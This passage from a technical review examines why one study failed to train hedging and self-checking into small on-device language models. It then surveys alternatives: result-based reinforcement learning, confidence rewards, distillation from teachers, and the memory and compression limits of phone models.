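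*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports much higher AUCs, at least 0.86 even for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. But *PARALLAX* (2026) found that several published probes fell to near chance when retested with corrected code, and Mittal and Mittal cite its finding that some benchmarks put the right answer in the model's input. It is safer to conclude that models of 1 to 2 billion parameters carry a modest signal at some positions and layers. Sadasivan's compression of Gemma to four bits probably did not erase the signal by itself, since *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found one in larger models with the same compression.

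A probe can also fail on new prompts when the information is still present in the model's activations. Orgad and colleagues found that probes did not carry over between tasks that require different skills. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks usually read nearly unrelated directions. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes that were almost perfect on simple statements scored close to 0 on negated ones when they read early layers, consistently classifying true statements as false. If Sadasivan's new prompts posed a different kind of task, the probe could have collapsed for this reason.

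The original 0.683 may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task from its activations before it wrote anything, with an AUC of 0.881. Removing the effect of prompt length lowered the AUC to 0.842. Since no answer existed yet, the probe must have been picking up something about the task. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) adds that once difficulty is known, activations early in the reasoning do little to improve predictions across questions, though they still help to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A cooking probe could likewise learn that Gemma is good at sauces and bad at regional dishes, which would be little use on a new mixture of questions.

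Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. Errors that draw on real associations produce activations much like those behind correct answers, so they are harder to detect than errors without such associations, whose activations look different. A model that says Mornay is based on velouté is recalling a real French sauce, so the error would be hard to detect from activations anywhere in the response. This explanation predicts the same failure as Sadasivan's account without appealing to style.

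Probing the same responses at the word "velouté" could distinguish between the two explanations. The probe should do better there if style at the end of the response hides the truth, but no better if the model is recalling a real but wrong association. Sadasivan did not test earlier tokens.

Neither explanation accounts for the failures of training. When Roy and colleagues pushed activations along the direction their probes had found, they corrected no wrong answers in any of seven models, so a direction that predicts errors may give no control over them. By the same reasoning, the lack of such a direction doesn't prevent training from changing behaviour. A data set made mostly of essays is enough to explain the failure with Qwen3-1.7B.

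### What the study refutes and what it did not try

The study does refute the gains in Sadasivan's first draft. It also gives good grounds for rejecting the particular training recipe and the particular probe. Beyond those, much remains untested:

| Approach | What failed | What Sadasivan did not try |
|---|---|---|
| Training | SFT and DPO on text from larger models, in three students | Text written by the student, hedges matched to the student's own errors, rewards for results |
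| Damping | Selected heads, for two dispositions in two models | The other five dispositions, other parts of the network |
| Detection | Linear probes on the last layers at the final token, on cooking questions | Answer tokens, middle layers, non-linear probes, the probabilities of the model's own words |

Sadasivan also tested no model above 2.3 billion parameters. Maiya and colleagues successfully trained characters into models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and on-policy training has raised accuracy at 1.7 and 3 billion. Those experiments used different data and mostly measured manner or accuracy, so they don't show that his recipe would have worked on a larger model.

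One author did all of this work, and by early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. Tinman Lab's page repeats the conclusion and lists no further results. It also places the failure at "sub-billion scale", although three of the five models were larger. The work would be easy to check, because Sadasivan released his code, the saved activations and the judges' labels. Rerunning the probe on the saved data needs no graphics processor, and repeating the probe experiment from scratch takes about half an hour on a consumer card.

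Sadasivan thinks the most promising direction is to reward results in fields where a program can check them. For example, a model could learn persistence on programming tasks if it were rewarded only when its revised code passes the tests, and not merely for writing "let me reconsider".

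## Other routes for small on-device models

Sadasivan's student models learned to imitate careful text. A model can instead attempt problems itself and learn from whether its answers are right.

### Rewarding results

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning (250 steps of PPO with four attempts per puzzle), Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

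The models differed in their habits before training. Qwen already verified some of its results and backtracked, which means abandoning an approach that isn't working. Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so Llama had little to build on. To test this explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then repeated the reinforcement learning:

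| Examples used before reinforcement learning | Llama's final score |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Placeholder text, as long as the real reasoning | 30–35% |
| Reasoning with checks and backtracking | Comparable to Qwen's or better |
| The same kind of reasoning, but only wrong answers | The same as with correct answers |

The results with placeholder text rule out length as the explanation, and those with wrong answers show that Llama didn't need to copy correct solutions. The examples introduced the habits, and the reward then selected among them. After training on all four habits in the study, Llama checked and backtracked more, but less often worked backwards from the target or set intermediate goals.

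This supports Sadasivan's suggestion of rewarding results, and it gives imitation a smaller role, as preparation for reinforcement learning. But Countdown answers are unusually easy to check. A model that reaches 35 when the target is 32 can detect the error immediately, but it has no comparable check for a wrong answer about a sauce. Gandhi and colleagues also successfully prepared Llama with 8.3 million tokens of general mathematical text rich in these habits, but they again measured the result on Countdown.

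Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "too high" and just tried combinations until one worked. A count of checking phrases would have fallen, even though the model was still testing its answers. By contrast, Sadasivan's student model wrote the phrases but did not correct more errors.

A developer can also reward correction directly. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to answer mathematics problems twice, with a bonus for turning a wrong first answer into a right second one. Before training, accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. After training, it rose from 60.0% to 64.4%. The share of problems on which the model changed a right answer to a wrong one fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share it corrected rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. The model had mainly learned when to leave an answer alone, so it was responding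 to errors rather than revising by habit. However, Gemini is much larger than a model that runs on a phone.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt, because a confident guess never scores worse than a hedged one. One remedy is to have the model state its confidence c, from 0 to 1, and subtract the squared error of that statement:

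reward = correct − (c − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is

p² − (c − p)²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence c equals its probability p of being right. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%. If it is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 30% of the other, and states those confidences, its average reward rises to (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. The formula therefore rewards telling likely right answers from likely wrong ones (discrimination) as well as calibration. In 2025, Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with this reward and improved its calibration without losing accuracy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

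Supervised fine-tuning can use the same information. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had two small models answer each of several hundred school mathematics problems ten times. If seven answers were right, the label for that problem was 70. They then trained each model to state this number after its answer, applying the training loss only to the confidence statement's tokens. Sadasivan's recipe did not use the student's own record in this way, and took its expressions of doubt from a teacher.

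The table shows how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance:

| | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after | Qwen2.5-1.5B, before | Qwen2.5-1.5B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Harder mathematics, not in training | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Science questions, not in training | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

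Llama also began to check its work, although none of the examples demonstrated this. Phrases such as "let me double-check" rose from under 1.5% of its answers to 20%, mostly where its stated confidence was low. Low confidence was associated with wrong answers, so the checking was at least indirectly related to error. Jang and colleagues did not directly compare how often the model checked right and wrong answers. They also note that some low-confidence responses fell into long, repetitive loops.

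They also trained Llama on random confidence labels. Four-fifths of the extra length disappeared, and accuracy was only half a point above the untrained model's, so the content of the labels mattered. But the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy still fell from 0.21 to about 0.11. True labels brought it down to 0.06. A model can look better calibrated just because it no longer claims near-certainty every time, so the separation of right answers from wrong ones is the more convincing result.

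A scaffold can also use a model's stated confidence to decide when to retry. In one version, the model stated its confidence before answering, and the software requested a new attempt whenever confidence was low. Retrying 226 of 1,319 problems produced a net gain of 106 right answers, or 8 percentage points, though some of that gain only made up for the accuracy lost by asking for confidence first. A phone would need extra calls for only 17% of problems.

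Longer answers alone are much weaker evidence of a disposition to check. Padarha trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on a 7-billion-parameter teacher's responses, giving more weight to those that a program scored highly. On school mathematics, the student reached 91.5%, above the teacher's 88.6%. After training, its wrong answers were 1.92 times as long as its right ones, up from 1.07 times before. The study did not measure whether the extra text contained any checks, so the results show a gain in capability but don't establish such a disposition.

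### Strong teachers and small students

Developers usually choose the best available model as a teacher, but a small student may not benefit from it. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that students with up to 3 billion parameters did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. Mixing long and short solutions, or solutions from large and small teachers, worked better than using either kind alone.

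One likely reason is that errors accumulate. If a student gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it completes a 30-step solution 74% of the time and a 300-step one 5% of the time. Long solutions suit a strong teacher because it recovers from its mistakes, but a student that copies the length without that ability is worse off. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) adds that developers train reasoning models to solve problems, without rewarding solutions that a small model can learn from. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) cites evidence that even a small amount of long training data can sharply harm small students.

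In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (April 2026), however, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase questioned how much the capacity gap between teacher and student matters when choosing a teacher. They repeated experiments by Li and colleagues and also compared each student with its performance before distillation, which the original experiments had not done. Distillation had made most students worse at mathematics, whichever teacher they had. The original comparison had therefore mostly ranked teachers by how much they harmed their students. It had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

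They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and used every problem each teacher had solved. When the teachers differed in size, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks, and the smallest students did better with the weaker teacher on eight of them. When the teachers differed in the length of their reasoning, distillation consistently helped on 10 tasks, and the smallest students did better with the short-reasoning teacher on only two. Where the teachers' own scores were far apart, the stronger teacher was at least as good a choice, mostly because it supplied more correct examples, not better reasoning.

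The size mismatch between teacher and student therefore has a real but often modest effect, and the evidence that long reasoning harms small students is less consistent than the 2025 results suggested. Kajitsuka and colleagues ran most configurations only once, on small test sets, so results on individual tasks could reverse if the runs were repeated. Their comparison with the untrained student is more useful, because without it a developer could pick the best of several teachers without noticing that all of them make the student worse.

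### One student, measured task by task

An overall score can also hide worse performance on one part of a task. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (July 2026), Chaganti trained Qwen3-0.6B student models to turn a news article into a short summary, a list of topics and five labels, such as its tone and urgency. Some students learned from 401 articles processed by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, while others had a teacher of the same size that was not trained to reason at length. All the students saw only the teachers' final output, so lengthy reasoning could not interfere with their training.

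Three judge models from other families scored 93 new articles. The summary score is the share of eight yes-or-no checks passed, and a faithful summary is one that the article supports. Results for trained students are averages of three training runs:

| | Summary checks passed | Faithful summaries | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained student | 56.3% | 69.9% | 47.9% |
| Untrained student, two or three examples in prompt | 70.2% | 82.8% | 58.5% |
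| Student of the reasoning teacher | 75.1% | 73.1% | 55.3% |
| Student of the other teacher | 56.9% | 77.8% | 57.8% |
| Reasoning teacher | 88.6% | 95.7% | 67.7% |

The reasoning teacher's student closed 58% of the gap in summary quality and took 0.8 seconds per article instead of 39. Most of its advantage over the other student came from naming specific points. But it invented details when it had little material. On the 22 shortest articles, only 55% of its summaries were faithful, compared with 64% for the untrained student and 74% for the other teacher's students. The difference from the untrained student is about two articles, so Chaganti rightly treats it as suggestive rather than as a measured effect. It fits the pattern in which a student copies a teacher's confidence without the teacher's grounds for it.

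Prompting did better than training on two of the three measures. Its lead was largest for the tone label, where examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 32.6% to 74.7%, while training reached only 34.1%. This gain from examples is larger than earlier work would predict. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 small models in *Demystifying Small Language Models for Edge Deployment* and found that five examples raised average accuracy by only 2.1%, with smaller benefits in smaller models. A few examples can show a model how an editor uses the word "analytical", but they cannot supply the common sense and general knowledge that those tests mostly covered.

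Disagreement among the students from the three training runs can also be used to flag uncertain labels. For sentiment, accuracy was 77.6% when all three students gave an article the same label and 50.0% when they disagreed. Running all three takes only about 2.4 seconds. The method failed for the label describing an article's depth, where the students often agreed on the wrong answer.

### What phones run

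These experiments cover the sizes that phones now use. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the usual limit for flagship phones at about 4 billion parameters at four bits each, or 2 GB of weights. Google's Gemini Nano is available on more than 140 million devices, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026), and its next version is based on Gemma 4. 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that the faster of the two variants previewed in April derives from Gemma 4 E2B, the largest model in Sadasivan's study.

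Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives the memory needed for text after compression to a mixture of two-bit and four-bit weights:

| Model | Original weights | Compressed weights | Cache for 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 4.6 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.05 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0 GB | 2.3 GB | 0.14 GB |

The cache figures weaken the argument for moving prompts into the weights to save memory. E2B's cache for 32,000 tokens takes less than a quarter of the memory that Qwen3-0.6B's takes for 2,000. E2B's cache is small because most of its layers attend only to nearby text, 20 of its 35 layers reuse other layers' keys and values, and the software stores each number in one byte. On a phone running E2B, a long prompt still takes time to process initially, but it uses very little memory.

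A short prompt may still work less well on a small model than on a large one. E2B scores 94.6% on IFEval and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma scores 98.9%, but on IFBench, which uses less familiar instructions, E2B scores 38.0% and the larger model 76.0%. Google DeepMind also reports that including training data to encourage hedging and refusals improved factual accuracy. E2B still did not hedge in the right places in Sadasivan's cooking test, though the data may have helped elsewhere.

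Apple's phones have used a model of about 3 billion parameters, which Apple (2025) compressed to two bits per weight. In June 2026, Apple announced a successor of the same size and a 20-billion-parameter model for its most capable devices. The larger model stays in flash storage, and the software loads between 1 and 4 billion of its parameters into working memory, depending on the request. The software selects these parameters for the whole prompt and updates the selection only occasionally, because flash is too slow to reload them for every token.

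Harder requests can go to a server, where Apple runs its own larger models. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, apps can also use cloud models such as Claude and Gemini, and can change models, tools and instructions within a session. Training a disposition into the phone's model does not change the model on the server. The app can send both models the same instructions, but they may respond differently, so a developer who wants them to hedge consistently has to test both.

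### The size of an adapter

Apps can also add a trained behaviour to a shared model through a LoRA adapter. Apple released a toolkit in 2025 for training adapters of rank 32. Each adapter works with only one version of the base model, so developers must retrain it whenever Apple updates the model. Apple recommends trying the base model thoroughly before training an adapter.

For a weight matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, an adapter of rank r contains

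r(d_in + d_out)

numbers. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (2025) provides a realistic case, with rank-32 adapters on seven matrices in every layer of Llama-3.2-1B:

| Matrices in one layer | Inputs and outputs | Numbers in the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 2,048 and 2,048 | 2 × 131,072 |
| Key and value | 2,048 and 512 | 2 × 81,920 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 2,048 and 8,192, in either order | 3 × 327,680 |
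| Total | | 1,409,024 |

Over 16 layers, this comes to about 22.5 million numbers, or 45 MB at two bytes each. The model's own weights take about 620 MB at four bits each.

In the same model, each prompt token takes 32,768 bytes of cache, so the rank-32 adapter uses as much memory as a prompt of about 1,380 tokens. Replacing a 20-token instruction to flag doubtful answers with this adapter would therefore use more memory. At rank 8, the break-even point falls to about 340 tokens. A developer can avoid the extra memory use by permanently merging the adapter into the model's weights, but then the app needs its own copy of the model. The reason to replace a short instruction with an adapter is that the adapter might produce behaviour the prompt cannot.

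### Compression and trained behaviour

Compressing a model could undo some of its training. Apple's two-bit method allows each weight only four values, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a shared scale. With a scale of 1, weights of 0.30 and 0.35 both become 0.5, so compression would erase a trained change from one to the other. It would enlarge a change from −0.02 to 0.03 into a jump from −0.5 to 0.5. Compression therefore erases most small changes and enlarges a few, which could weaken or distort a disposition. Developers can reduce the damage by simulating the rounding during training, as Apple and Google do, or by storing an adapter separately at higher precision.

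The measured losses from compression are modest. Apple reports that compressing its phone model lowered its score from 67.8% to 64.4% on MMLU and from 85.1% to 82.3% on IFEval, even with adapters added to recover some of the lost quality. Its server model, compressed to 3.6 bits, rose slightly on IFEval, so a change of a point or so may be noise. These tests measure knowledge and instruction following, not whether a compressed model still hedges when it should.

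Chaganti ran every local model at four bits, so his results show that training can change a compressed model's behaviour, but not how compression affected that change. He also cites a finding that summarising models sometimes invent less after pruning, which compresses a model by removing weights, because they rely more on the source. Compression therefore need not make a disposition worse, but its effect on trained hedging or checking remains uncertain. A developer can measure the effect on hedging by asking the original and compressed models the same questions and comparing how often each hedges when it is right and when it is wrong.
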